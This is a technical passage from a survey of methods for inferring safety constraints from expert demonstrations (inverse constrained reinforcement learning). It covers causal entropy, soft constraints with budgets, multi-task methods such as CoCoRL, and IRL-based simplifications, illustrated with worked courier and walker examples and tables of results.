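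In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, McPherson, Stocking and Sastry use causal entropy to infer constraints. The calculation again starts at the end of the episode. Set Vₜ₊₁(s) = 0 for t = T, and then for t = T, T − 1 and so on down to 1 compute

Qₜ(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′|s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′)

Vₜ(s) = (1/β) ln Σₐ exp(β Qₜ(s, a))

πₜ(a|s) = exp(β (Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s))).

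The sum over a includes only permitted actions, and all other actions have probability 0. Q and V are called soft values because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum used in ordinary backward induction, and it approaches that maximum as β grows. For the icy walk with both routes open, V is ln(0.368 + 0.135) = −0.69.

This differs from the earlier backward pass in how it averages over outcomes. For the bus, the causal recursion averages the values themselves, 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × (−10) = −9.1. The trajectory version averages their exponentials and then takes the logarithm, which gives −3.3 because the lucky outcome dominates the average. Walking is worth −4, so the bus looks better than walking under the trajectory version but much worse under the causal recursion.

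### A limit on the chance of harm

When transitions are random, a rule that an agent must never enter the water may leave it with no permitted action, since almost any step near the river carries some risk. McPherson and colleagues therefore attach a chance threshold ψ to each forbidden state. The agent may not take an action whose probability of leading directly to that state is greater than ψ. A threshold of 0 allows no risk, and a threshold of 1 removes the constraint. Forbidden actions need no threshold because the agent fully controls which actions it takes.

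If the threshold for the water is 0.05, the walker may not use the bank, where the chance of falling in is 0.1. She then takes the path behind the trees with probability 1 instead of 0.27, so every recorded walk there becomes 3.7 times as probable.

The chance threshold applies to each step separately. An agent that takes a permitted risk of 0.05 at each of 20 steps has a 64% chance of at least one accident, so the threshold is much weaker than a limit of the same size on the whole episode.

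McPherson and colleagues choose between constraints using the soft value at the start, V₁(s₁). Averaged over chance, the log-probability of the expert's choices is β times the difference between her expected total reward and V₁. A constraint changes only V₁ in this expression, so the best constraint lowers V₁ as much as possible without ruling out any recorded action. Their algorithm computes the effect of every candidate in the same backward pass, without a forward pass.

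The method treats this relation as exact for every recording, but it holds only on average. Suppose the river floods on half of all days, whatever the courier does, and a candidate constraint matters only in a flood. The constraint cannot change the probability of her choices on a dry day, but it lowers V₁, and the method counts that as evidence equally on flood days and dry days. The two kinds of day balance out over many recordings, but with only a handful the method may rank the candidates wrongly.

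The data also determine the threshold. A lower ψ never raises V₁, so the method uses the lowest value that permits every recorded step and at least one action in each state. If the riskiest recorded step near the water had a 3% chance of a fall, ψ is 0.03. This value estimates how much risk the expert accepts, but it is based on the single riskiest step. If one walker in a hundred takes the icy bank, the threshold rises to 0.1 and the model permits every walker to take it.

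The test used 100 simulated demonstrations on a grid with eight directions of movement. Each move had a 0.1 chance of slipping in one of the other seven directions. The first five constraints the algorithm chose were correct. The sixth was wrong and lay on the edge of the area the demonstrations covered, and the algorithm missed the true constraints beyond that edge. By then each new constraint improved the fit very little, so a suitable stopping rule would have helped.

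McPherson and colleagues fixed ψ at 0.25 for every state, so the test does not show how well the method estimates risk tolerance. A deliberate step enters the intended cell with probability 0.9, while a slip enters any particular neighbouring cell with probability 0.1/7, or about 0.014. Away from the edges of the grid, any ψ between these two probabilities would have ruled out the same actions.

### Causal entropy in continuous spaces

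The computation grows roughly with the cube of the number of states, so ten times as many states take about a thousand times as long. Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, developed a version for continuous states and actions. A neural network turns each state-action pair into a list of features φᵢ(s, a), numbers between 0 and 1, and each feature has a price λᵢ ≥ 0. The cost of the pair is the sum of its features times their prices, and the recursion becomes

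Qₜ(s, a) = r(s, a) − Σᵢ λᵢ φᵢ(s, a) + γ E[Vₜ₊₁(s′)],

with an integral over actions in place of the sum in V. The method does not rule out any action completely, but a high enough price makes an action very unlikely.

Training alternates between the policy and the cost, as in Anwar and colleagues' method. A feature's weight in the cost rises if the learner's trajectories contain more of that feature than the expert's, and falls if they contain less. The same comparison is used to train the network that produces the features. The budget was 0 in every experiment, but in this method that only means the learner may not have more of a weighted feature than the expert has, so the expert's own cost need not be zero.

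Baert and colleagues proved that the method converges when there are finitely many states and actions and the features are fixed. The proof does not cover the neural network version.

They tested the effect of randomness on a grid where the agent sometimes moves to a random neighbouring cell regardless of its action. As these random moves became more frequent, their method earned a little less reward and broke the constraint slightly more often. ICRL and a variant of it, both based on trajectory entropy, worked when randomness was low but failed when it was high. An adversarial baseline similar to Anwar and colleagues' always earned the most reward because it never learned to satisfy the constraint.

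The method also did well on simulated robots, earning more reward with fewer violations than the other methods on an inverted pendulum, a walking robot and the half-cheetah, and about matching them on the ant. These environments are deterministic, so causal entropy cannot explain the advantage. Part of it seems to come from pretraining the feature network to compress and reconstruct the trajectories. Without pretraining, the share of time steps with a violation rose from 0.2% to 22% for a swimming robot.

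The same robot's violation rate depends heavily on β. Baert and colleagues used an entropy bonus 1/β of 0.0001. The violation rate was 12% with a bonus ten times larger and 33% with one ten times smaller. A user who doesn't know the true constraint could not measure these rates or use them to choose β.

On a highway task built from recorded traffic, where other drivers are unpredictable, the method outperformed the others by a wide margin. Some episodes began with the car already violating the true constraint, so no method brought violations to zero, and neither did an agent trained on that constraint.

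### When the expert may incur some cost

Suppose the icy walker has a budget of 0.05 falls per walk. The bank carries a 10% risk of a fall, so she can take it on every second walk. McPherson and colleagues' method would set the threshold to 0.1 because she sometimes takes that risk, and would then permit the bank on every walk. Under Scobee and Sastry's original method, a single recorded fall would make the water itself count as permitted.

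When the budget is above zero, an expert's visit to a state no longer shows that the state has zero cost, because the constraint applies only to her average cost. For example, if falling into the water has a cost of 1, one fall in 20 walks gives an average of 0.05, which is within any budget of at least 0.05. Liu and colleagues give this as a reason for inferring soft constraints, since random transitions can lead even a careful expert into a violation.

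But averages from small samples are noisy. If the walker's true rate is exactly 0.05, there is a 46% chance that 50 recorded walks contain three or more falls, which would put her recorded average over budget. With five falls, the recorded average is 0.1, and the cost of the water could be at most 0.5. The learner could then fall in twice as often as the true constraint allows.

Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, were the first to infer a cost with a budget on its expected total, as in a standard CMDP. Their method repeats two steps:

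1. Find the policy with the highest reward whose expected cost is within the budget α, and add it to a collection of past learner policies.
2. Change the cost function so that the cheapest policy in the collection costs as much as possible, while the expert's expected cost stays within α.

For the courier with a budget of 1, who takes each bridge once a day, the method needs to change the costs only once. The learner starts with no costs and takes the short bridge twice a day. The method then chooses costs that make the learner's total as large as possible while keeping the expert's total at or below 1. The learner's total is twice the cost of the short bridge, and the expert's is the cost of the short bridge plus that of the long one. The best choice is a cost of 1 for the short bridge and 0 for the long one, which is the true constraint. The budget then allows the learner one short crossing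 a day on average, the same as the expert.

In practice, finding the cheapest policy in the collection at every update is awkward, so Gaurav and colleagues instead raise the average cost of a mixture of all past policies. The cost function minimises

−Jᶜ(mixture) + w max(0, Jᶜ(expert) − α),

where w is a fixed penalty weight. They used 15, after finding that 1.5 was too small.

Older policies stay in the mixture, so the cost of a region can stay high after the current learner has stopped going there. Without the mixture, training on one grid diverged or cycled. The mixture also gives more weight to policies and trajectories unlike the expert's, so that the two terms do not push the cost of the same state in opposite directions. The method measures similarity by fitting a probability density to the expert's state-action pairs and checking which of the learner's pairs are unlikely under it.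 This weighting improved results only slightly.

If the expected cost exceeds the budget, the policy step first changes the policy to lower the cost, whatever happens to the reward. Once the policy is within budget again, an ordinary PPO update improves the reward. For example, a learner that takes the short bridge with probability 0.7 each time has an expected cost of 1.4. The correction lowers the probability to 0.5, the PPO update may raise it a little, and the next correction brings it back, so the budget holds only approximately. The experiments on the simulated robots and one of the driving tasks replace this policy step with a faster existing implementation that uses a Lagrange multiplier.

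### How well the soft constraint came out

Gaurav and colleagues measured the mean squared error between the learned cost and the true cost, averaged over five training runs. In the two CartPole tasks, a cart has to balance a pole while staying in, or returning to, a permitted region. The ant and the half-cheetah again have a wall behind them, at −1 instead of −3.

| Environment | Gaurav and colleagues | ICRL | Adversarial baseline |
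|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Grid B | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| CartPole, move right | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| CartPole, stay in the middle | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Ant | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The proposed method had the smallest error every time. Another measure compared where the expert and the learner spent their time. On HalfCheetah, ICRL came closer to the expert by this measure, with a distance of 7.5 against 10.2, although its cost function was seven times less accurate.

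The comparison disadvantages ICRL, which assumes that the expert never violates the constraint, but the CartPole experts could start in a costly region and had budgets of 30 and 50 for episodes of up to 200 steps. Gaurav and colleagues also acknowledge that ICRL may need more careful tuning for each task.

The grid experiments use a budget of 0.99, which is meant to rule out any state with a cost of 1. This works for a policy that does the same thing in every episode, because a single visit would exceed the budget. But a policy that chooses at random could make one such visit in 99% of episodes and still stay within the budget on average.

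Adding a 10% chance of slipping to Grid A reduced the error from 0.08 to 0.02, apparently because the agent visited more states and so gave the method more to learn from. At 30% the error was 0.03, and at 50% it was back to 0.08 because the demonstrations had become too noisy.

Recorded highway traffic has no true cost to compare with, but the learned constraint looks plausible. It requires a gap to the car in front of about 60 to 80 metres at 72 km/h and 125 to 150 metres at 144 km/h, which is about 3 to 4 seconds of driving at either speed.

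The method has no β, so it cannot treat a poor choice as a mistake. Gaurav and colleagues expect that if the demonstrator is suboptimal, the method would learn a different constraint under which her behaviour is optimal.

### Which budget, and which cost?

Multiplying the cost and the budget by the same positive number does not change which policies are allowed. If the short bridge costs 2 and the budget is 2, the courier may do exactly what she could do when both were 1. The Lagrange multiplier λ falls from 4 to 2, so the penalty for a short crossing is still 4. Because one cannot infer the scale from recordings, Gaurav and colleagues fix the budget in advance and learn only the cost. They note that this loses no generality as long as the cost can take any value.

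However, their network ends in a sigmoid, so no cost can exceed 1, and the choice of budget then matters. These are the costs that their objective would assign to the courier's bridges if she takes each of them once a day:

| Budget fixed at | Short bridge | Long bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | no cost explains her | no cost explains her |

With a budget of 1.5, the short bridge cannot cost more than 1, so the method has to assign a cost to the harmless long bridge to stop the learner from making extra short crossings. With a budget of 2, even two short crossings fit within the budget, and the method can't explain why the expert makes only one. Gaurav and colleagues saw the same tendency on their grids. When they raised the budget from 0.99 to 2.99 and 5.99, more states received a high cost and the error grew. The user therefore has to know roughly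 how many of the worst steps an expert may take per episode.

Knowing the right budget does not guarantee learning the right cost. Gaurav and colleagues prove that the original two steps, without the mixture, end with a learner that behaves like the expert if rewards are non-negative, there are finitely many policies, and no other policy has the same reward as the expert's. The courier example does not meet the last condition, because her reward is 16 whichever bridge she takes first. The proof relies on a cost proportional to the reward, scaled so that the expert uses exactly the budget. Any policy with a higher reward then exceeds the budget.

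For the courier, this gives costs of 10/16 = 0.625 for the short bridge and 6/16 = 0.375 for the long one. These costs explain her two crossings as well as the true costs of 1 and 0 do, but they in effect cap her earnings and are unrelated to wear on the bridge. The two explanations give different results on a day with three crossings. Under the true costs, she may take the short bridge once. Under the cap, she could not complete the day, because even three crossings by the long bridge cost 1.125, which is over budget.

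## Experts with different goals who share a constraint

Recordings of a single task fit more than one explanation, because a constraint changes an expert's behaviour only where obeying it lowers her reward. For example, we can't tell from the courier's recordings whether the ferry is forbidden, because it gives less reward than the long bridge and she would avoid it either way.

Suppose a second courier carries crates, for which the ferry pays 12 and the bridges pay the same as before. The short bridge is forbidden to both couriers. If the ferry is permitted, the second courier takes it and earns 24 a day. If it is forbidden, she takes the long bridge and earns 12. Her recordings therefore show whether the ferry is forbidden.

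We can conclude that the ferry is permitted if we see her take it and trust that she is careful, but we can conclude that it is forbidden only if we know what reward she would have received for taking it. One of the two main methods for learning from several tasks uses only evidence of what is permitted, so it doesn't need the rewards. The other also uses evidence of what is forbidden, so it does need them.

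### Mixing safe behaviour

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, present the method that needs no rewards, which they call CoCoRL. It describes each state-action pair by a list of features f(s, a), numbers between 0 and 1, such as whether a car is speeding. A policy's feature totals are

F(π) = E[Σₜ f(sₜ, aₜ)].

Lindner and colleagues discount these sums over an infinite horizon. Here the sums run from step 1 to step T with γ = 1, which does not affect the argument below. Each cost is a weighted sum of the features, c(s, a) = φ · f(s, a), so the expected cost of a policy is Jᶜ(π) = φ · F(π). With finitely many states and actions, any cost function can be written this way, because every state-action pair can have its own feature. The weights φ and the budget α are unknown.

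CoCoRL accepts a policy if its feature totals lie in the convex hull of the experts' totals. This means that F(π) = Σᵢ wᵢ F(πᵢ), where πᵢ is the policy of expert i and the weights wᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. Since each expert stays within budget,

Jᶜ(π) = Σᵢ wᵢ φ · F(πᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ wᵢ α = α.

The proof works for any φ and α, so it covers any number of constraints at once. It assumes the experts are safe, but they may be poor at their own tasks.

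Suppose there are two features, x and y, and two experts with totals (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.4). The point (0.1, 0.2) is halfway between them, so it is safe. An agent could reach it by tossing a coin before each episode to decide which expert to copy, and any other policy with the same totals has the same expected cost. The point (0.2, 0.4) is outside the hull, and the demonstrations fit both a rule that allows it and a rule that forbids it. It is safe if x may go up to 0.2 and y up to 0.4. But if the rule is 2x + y ≤ 0.4, each expert exactly reaches the limit, and (0.2, 0.4) has twice the allowed cost.

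The hull also leaves out (0, 0), which seems the safest point if the features count harmful events. If we knew that no weight in φ was negative, we could add every point whose feature values are both no higher than those of a certified point. The hull is built without this assumption. Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no larger set is certain to be safe, because the true constraint might permit only the hull.

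With more assumptions, some policies are provably unsafe. Suppose one courier never takes the short bridge and another takes it once a day on average. Suppose also that each courier's routine is optimal for a reward that is linear in the number of short crossings, and that the second prefers her own routine to the first's. The second courier's reward must then rise with each short crossing, so any average above 1 would earn her more and must be over budget. In the example with two features, the same reasoning doesn't settle whether (0.2, 0.4) is safe.

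The hull's faces are flat, so each one defines a linear inequality, which is equivalent to a cost with a budget. CoCoRL adds these costs to a new task and solves the resulting CMDP. The number of learned costs may differ from the number of real ones.

### How many experts, and how many recordings of each

A safe set can be too small to be useful. With one expert, the hull is a single point. Lindner and colleagues therefore ask how much reward the hull gives up on a new task compared with the true constraint. They assume that the new reward comes from the same distribution as the experts' rewards and that all of them are linear in the features. The best safe policy is then at a corner of the true safe set, and nothing is lost if some expert has already demonstrated that corner. If there are N corners and the experts are optimal, the probability of any loss is at most δ after

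k ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − δ/N)

experts. For 10 corners and δ = 0.1, that is 459 experts. The bound is loose, and keeping one factor that the proof discards brings the number down to 37. The number of corners matters more. With n constraints and d features it is typically of order n to the power d/2, so with four constraints, going from 4 features to 10 multiplies it by 64.

The experts' totals also have to be estimated from recordings. Over T steps, the cost of one trajectory lies between 0 and T. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, then gives

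M ≥ T² ln(nk/δ) / (2ε²)

recordings per expert to ensure, with probability 1 − δ, that no policy in the hull exceeds a budget by more than ε. For 4 constraints, 20 experts, 10 steps, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.5, M is 1,476. The published bound for the discounted setting is too low because its proof drops a square. It grows with 1/(1 − γ), which plays the part of T, when it should grow with the square of that number.

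Few data sets contain so many recordings of one person with unchanged habits. Lindner and colleagues also describe a stricter hull, which keeps only the points that would be inside for every possible set of true totals within the margins of error. With few recordings, this hull may be empty.

### Grids and an intersection

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on 10-by-10 grids with 20 goal cells and four constraints on how often the agent could visit ten other cells. The agent made a random move 20% of the time. Over 100 random seeds, CoCoRL consistently returned safe policies, and with more demonstrations their reward approached the highest a safe policy could earn. Three baselines that used inverse reinforcement learning to express the constraints as part of the reward all produced unsafe policies, even the one that knew the experts' rewards.

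Another baseline picked the expert policy that earned the most under the new reward. It did exactly as well as CoCoRL on the original goals and on new ones. A linear reward is always highest at a corner of the hull, and every corner is a demonstration, so CoCoRL was also choosing among the experts on these tests. The two methods differed only when the random moves stopped, which made the copied policies unsafe, while CoCoRL planned again and stayed within the limits.

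The second test was a simulated four-way intersection, where drivers had different destinations and preferences for speed and steering. The constraints allowed speeding and following too closely in up to 20% of steps each, driving off the road in up to 10% and collisions in up to 5%, so a policy could count as safe and still crash. CoCoRL stayed within the limits in all settings and needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards. With fewer demonstrations, the optimiser sometimes found no policy inside the hull, and the car fell back on waiting in front of the intersection, which earned no reward.

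CoCoRL also stayed safe when the other drivers were more aggressive than those in the demonstrations, and when it had seen only left and right turns but had to drive straight on. CoCoRL accepts only mixtures of what experts did, but it could handle the new task because Lindner and colleagues built the hull from just four features, one for each kind of bad event. Driving straight on was acceptable if its rates of speeding, tailgating and so on fell inside the hull. Leaving direction out of the features relied on knowing beforehand that it doesn't matter for safety. If they had included the feature "went straight", its total would have been zero in every demonstration, and the hull would have ruled out the new task.

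### A game between a policy and a constraint

A kitchen robot should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce a method that requires the reward for each task and a class of candidate costs that contains the true one. The class might be all linear functions of a robot's speed, or all functions that a particular neural network can represent.

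With a single task, the learner should earn as much as possible while being at least as safe as the expert under every candidate:

maximise J(π) subject to Jᶜ(π) ≤ Jᶜ(π_E) for every c in the class,

where π_E is the expert's policy. Kim and colleagues solve this as a game between two parts of the algorithm, a policy player and a constraint player:

1. The constraint player proposes a cost c.
2. The policy player finds the policy with the highest reward whose expected cost is at most Jᶜ(π_E), the expert's own cost.
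3. The constraint player compares the expert with all the learner's policies so far. It picks the cost under which they exceed the expert's cost by the most on average, minus a regularisation term that keeps its choices stable.
4. After many rounds of steps 2 and 3, the algorithm returns the cost that does best on validation data.

Gaurav and colleagues' method for soft constraints also compares the expert with a mixture of past policies, but it requires the user to supply the budget. Kim and colleagues use the expert's own cost as the budget. They prove that in at least one round, the learned cost leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and exceeds the expert's true cost by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. This holds even if the expert is not optimal and the learned cost differs from the true one.

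Such a cost may still forbid too much. Many algorithms reward a learner for varying its actions, so the learner will sometimes take the ferry. The first courier never does, so the constraint player gains by assigning a cost to the ferry. Without the ferry, the learner can still match this courier perfectly, but it would fail with the crates.

In the multi-task version, each task has its own policy and Lagrange multiplier λ, but all tasks share one cost. The budget is zero, and the constraint player may propose only costs that keep every expert within it. If costs cannot be negative and the second courier takes the ferry, the constraint player cannot propose a cost that penalises the ferry.

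*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* adopts this approach to train functions that a controller uses to keep a machine inside a safe region.

### When the constraint carries over to a new task

Kim and colleagues give two conditions under which a learned constraint should work for rewards that were not in the data. One is that the experts vary enough to determine the cost of every state-action pair. By their count, this requires as many different optimal experts as there are pairs, each using her whole budget, so the 9-by-9 grid with eight moves per cell would need 648 experts. They consider determining every cost too strong a goal for realistic problems, since an agent needs an accurate constraint only for the state-action pairs its rewards will lead it to.

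The other condition is that the old and new tasks come from the same distribution. A learner that has seen enough tasks will then be about as safe as the experts on average over new ones, and earn about as much reward. The required number of tasks grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate costs. For 1,000 candidates, 95% confidence and an error of 0.1 per step, the formula gives about 2,100 tasks. Even then, the guarantee allows an extra cost of 0.3 per step, on a scale where costs run from −1 to 1. It also covers only the average, so the learner could be unsafe on a rare task.

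The proof has a gap when costs can be negative. It assumes that the learner's cost under a proposed constraint never exceeds the expert's, but the multi-task version only requires both costs to be at or below zero. Suppose the constraint player gives the short bridge a cost of 1 and the long bridge a cost of −1. The first courier crosses twice by the long bridge, for a total of −2. A learner that crosses once by each has a total of 0, which is within budget even though it has used the forbidden bridge. If costs cannot be negative, every expert's cost is exactly zero and the proof works, which covers hard constraints. A soft constraint fits the zero-budget form only if we subtract α/T from each step's cost, which makes some costs negative.

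### An ant in a maze

Kim and colleagues first tested single tasks in which a simulated ant had to keep below a speed limit or stay on one side of a slanted line. They used 20 expert trajectories for each task and considered only constraints that were linear functions of speed or position. Averaged over three runs, the error in the learned constraint fell from 0.249 after one round to 0.006 after ten for speed, and from 0.052 to 0.000 for the line. The learner earned more reward than the expert on both tasks. Its cost was lower than the expert's on the line task and slightly higher on the speed task.

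They also adapted Chou and colleagues' method, which learns from better routes that the experts did not take. Sampling whole trajectories was impractical for episodes of more than 1,000 steps, so they searched over policies instead and replaced the exact solver with a regression. The adapted version's errors were 0.246 and 0.311.

With noise added to the expert's actions, the algorithm no longer recovered the constraint exactly. The learner still earned more reward than the noisy expert and was just as safe, as the theory predicts.

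The test with several tasks used a maze whose walls the ant could walk through at a cost of 1 per step. The maze had ten goals along its right-hand side, with demonstrations for each, and a neural network represented the constraint. A network trained on one goal learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate networks and combining their outputs, by averaging or by taking the maximum, did not help. If only one expert in ten passes through a cell, the other nine networks may mark it as a wall and override the one trained on evidence that it is open. A single network trained on all ten goals approximately recovered the maze, and the learner matched the experts' reward and violations after one round.

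All ten goals were in the training data, so the experiment did not test whether the constraint works for a new goal. The ant's problem was also simplified, because a planner found the route on a 10-by-10 grid and pretrained controllers moved the ant in each of the four directions.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their work. Solving a constrained problem in every round can take more computation than the ordinary reinforcement learning used in IRL. Their theory also treats each expert's expected cost as known, although in practice it is estimated from a limited number of trajectories.

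### Certifying less or assuming more

Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL can only replay what experts have done, which may be far from the best policy on a new task. This was true on the grids with unchanged transitions, where CoCoRL did no better than picking an expert to copy. In the intersection task it did more than replay expert behaviour, but only because of the choice of features.

Their own method goes further because of the class of candidates. Suppose the two experts are again at (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.4), and the class contains only separate limits on x and y. Any limit in this class that permits both experts also permits (0.2, 0.4), so a learner could go there. If the true rule is 2x + y ≤ 0.4, it would use twice the budget, and more data from the same two experts would not reveal the mistake. CoCoRL would refuse (0.2, 0.4) under either rule, which is needlessly cautious if the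 limits really are separate.

CoCoRL can make the same kind of mistake if its features leave out something relevant. If driving straight on were dangerous for a reason that the four features did not capture, the hull would still have included it. When nobody knows what matters, however, CoCoRL can use one feature per state-action pair, though it then needs many more demonstrations. Kim and colleagues' method has no such cautious default with an unrestricted class, because the data do not determine the cost of anything that neither the experts nor the learner tried.

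### Recordings without labels

Both methods need to know which recordings belong together. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, start from an unsorted pile. They assume that there are K types of expert with different preferences and the same forbidden states. Their algorithm alternates between three steps:

1. Estimate the probability that each type produced each trajectory.
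2. Fit a reward to each type with maximum entropy IRL, counting each trajectory in proportion to these probabilities.
3. Add forbidden states with Scobee and Sastry's greedy search, scoring each candidate under the rewards of all the types together.

In the experiments, some walkers preferred grass and others preferred rocks, but none could enter water. On a 5-by-5 grid, the mean squared error of the learned constraint was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for McPherson and colleagues' method and 0.36 for the original ICRL algorithm. For a constraint that is either present or absent in each cell, an error of 0.027 amounts to fewer than one wrong cell per grid on average.

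However, telling the types apart contributed little to this result. When Shah and colleagues reran their method on 50 mixed data sets with only one type allowed, the error was 0.027, compared with 0.023 for two types. That difference is smaller than the variation between data sets. The advantage over the older methods may come from learning the reward, which those methods take as given.

Learning the reward as well as the constraint is risky because, as Gaurav and colleagues warned, many combinations of the two can produce the same trajectories. In Shah and colleagues' test, the algorithm gave water a negative reward for both types and also forbade it, so the reward and the constraint both account for the same avoidance. It also forbade some dry cells that no walker had visited. The user has to choose K, and the method handles only hard constraints.

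The experts may also differ in the constraints they obey. A lorry needs a longer gap to the vehicle in front than a car does. If we pool their recordings, the cars' behaviour makes short gaps look safe for lorries too. *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by learning a separate feasibility function for each type of expert. The method sorts whole trajectories by how often they visit each state and take each action there, since cars and lorries may look alike at any single step. It then applies the same kind of update as ICRL within each group, and trains a policy for each type with an extra term that keeps the policies distinct.

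The tests used two types of simulated robot, one with a wall behind it and the other with a wall in front. The table gives the share of test runs with a violation for each type, averaged over three training runs.

| Robot | One constraint for all (ICRL) | One constraint per type |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 100% and 50% | 0% and 0% |
| Ant | 0% and 67% | 0% and 0% |
| Walker | 100% and 100% | 31% and 25% |
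| Swimmer | 79% and 100% | 55% and 28% |

In tests on the ant and on a grid, the method also recovered after Qiao and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 20% of the first-round trajectories. In a preliminary test based on recorded highway traffic, it learned policies that kept a distance of more than 20 metres for one type of car and mostly more than 40 metres for the other.

Qiao and colleagues attribute the differences between types to their constraints, whereas Shah and colleagues attribute them to preferences. Given unlabelled recordings of the two couriers, one of whom takes the ferry, Shah and colleagues' method would infer that the ferry gives her a higher reward than it gives the other courier. Qiao and colleagues' method would assume that the reward is the same for both, and could conclude that the other courier is not allowed on board.

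## Whether a learned penalty can replace the constraint

With the right penalty λ per unit of cost, the best policy that satisfies the constraint also maximises the corrected reward r − λc, although other policies may do equally well. This suggests that we could learn the corrected reward with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), without the constraint. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that constraint inference needs no more complicated method.

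### Dropping the multiplier

Many methods for inferring constraints run three nested searches, for a cost c, a multiplier λ and a policy π. If the budget is the expert's own cost, as in Kim and colleagues' game, all three searches work on the same quantity:

gap = [J(π_E) − λJᶜ(π_E)] − [J(π) − λJᶜ(π)].

The objective is the expert's return under the corrected reward r − λc, minus the learner's. The policy search minimises this gap, and the searches over c and λ maximise it. The result can't be above zero, because the learner could always copy the expert. It reaches zero when the expert is optimal for r − λc.

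Suppose the courier always takes the long bridge, which pays 6, and never the short one, which pays 10. If the short bridge has a cost of 1 and λ is 3, she earns 12 a day, while a learner that takes the short bridge twice earns 14 after the charge, so the gap is −2. Once λ is 4 or more, the gap is 0. A cost of 4 with λ fixed at 1 has the same effect as a cost of 1 with λ at 4, because c and λ appear only as a product. The search over λ is therefore redundant if the candidate costs include every positive multiple of each candidate. A network that ends in a sigmoid, like Anwar and colleagues', does not meet this condition because its output can't exceed 1.

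Hugessen and colleagues also prove that if rewards and costs are weighted sums of the same features, any solution to a suitable IRL problem solves the constraint inference problem. However, this setting allows the cost to equal the reward. The short bridge then has a cost of 10 and the long one a cost of 6, so the corrected reward is zero everywhere and all behaviour is optimal, including the courier's. Assuming a known reward was supposed to rule out this trivial solution. In practice, an entropy term in the learner's objective helps to exclude it, because a learner with zero reward everywhere would choose bridges at random and would not match the courier.

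### The simpler method on five robots

The simplified algorithm trains a policy on the known reward minus the current cost, then updates the cost by comparing the learner with the expert, as Anwar and colleagues' method does. Hugessen and colleagues added three changes to stabilise training:

- a penalty on the squared cost of the expert's own state-action pairs, which should cost nothing if the expert is safe
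- separate critics (networks that predict future totals) for reward and cost, since the reward stays fixed while the cost keeps changing
- regular resets of the last layer of the cost critic, which help it keep up with those changes

They tested the method on five simulated robots, mostly with a ban on part of the x-axis, and trained each version five times. They measured the reward earned before the first violation and the share of episodes with any violation. The main comparison was with the three-level method of Anwar and colleagues, as implemented in a later benchmark.

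Even without the three changes, the simpler method had fewer violations, a statistically significant difference on three of four summary statistics. Its rewards were generally higher too, but not always significantly. With all three changes, it had significantly higher rewards on all four statistics and significantly fewer violations on three. The penalty on the expert's cost accounted for most of the improvement. Separate critics and resets helped slightly, and only in combination.

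Results varied widely between robots and between training runs, which the averages don't show. On two of the five robots, the simpler method did not clearly differ from the three-level method. In another test, on the half-cheetah, 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations contained constraint violations. Both methods still learned policies that almost never broke the constraint, and the simpler one earned significantly more reward only in the 20% case.

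The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of removing λ. The simpler method trains its policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old experience, whereas the three-level method uses PPO. When Hugessen and colleagues rebuilt the three-level method with SAC, it performed poorly. They conclude only that IRL can compete with the three-level method. They tested each learned cost only on the task it came from.

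### When the other route pays less

A penalty learned on one task may fail on another. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with an expert who always takes a route with a reward of 9 instead of a shortcut with a reward of 10. A ban on the shortcut explains this choice, and so does any penalty above 1. A penalty of 1.5, for example, lowers the shortcut's value to 8.5, below the other route's 9. If the other route's reward later drops to 8, an agent with this penalty takes the shortcut, while an agent with the ban still avoids it.

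A larger penalty would be safer. With a fixed horizon, some finite penalty is large enough to act as a ban, as long as a permitted action is always available. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max at each of T steps, an agent can gain at most T(r_max − r_min) by breaking the rule, so any penalty above this amount is enough. For a robot that earns between 0 and 3 per step over 1,000 steps, the bound is 3,000. But nothing in the recordings favours such a penalty over a much smaller one that also explains them.

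Maximum entropy IRL does learn a penalty with some margin. With β = 1 and a penalty of 1.5, the learner still takes the shortcut 38% of the time, so training keeps raising the penalty. At 5.6 the share is down to 1%, which leaves little to correct. This penalty would keep an optimal agent off the shortcut until the other route's reward fell below 4.4.

Hugessen and colleagues propose instead to reuse the learned penalty as a cost in a new constrained problem and find a new λ for it. In the route example, a cost of 1.5 on the shortcut with a budget of 0 bans the shortcut. The example is therefore an argument against reusing the corrected reward, but it doesn't rule out learning the cost by IRL. In practice, a neural network may give harmless states a small positive cost, and a budget of 0 would then forbid those too. The user has to choose a cut-off or allow a small budget.

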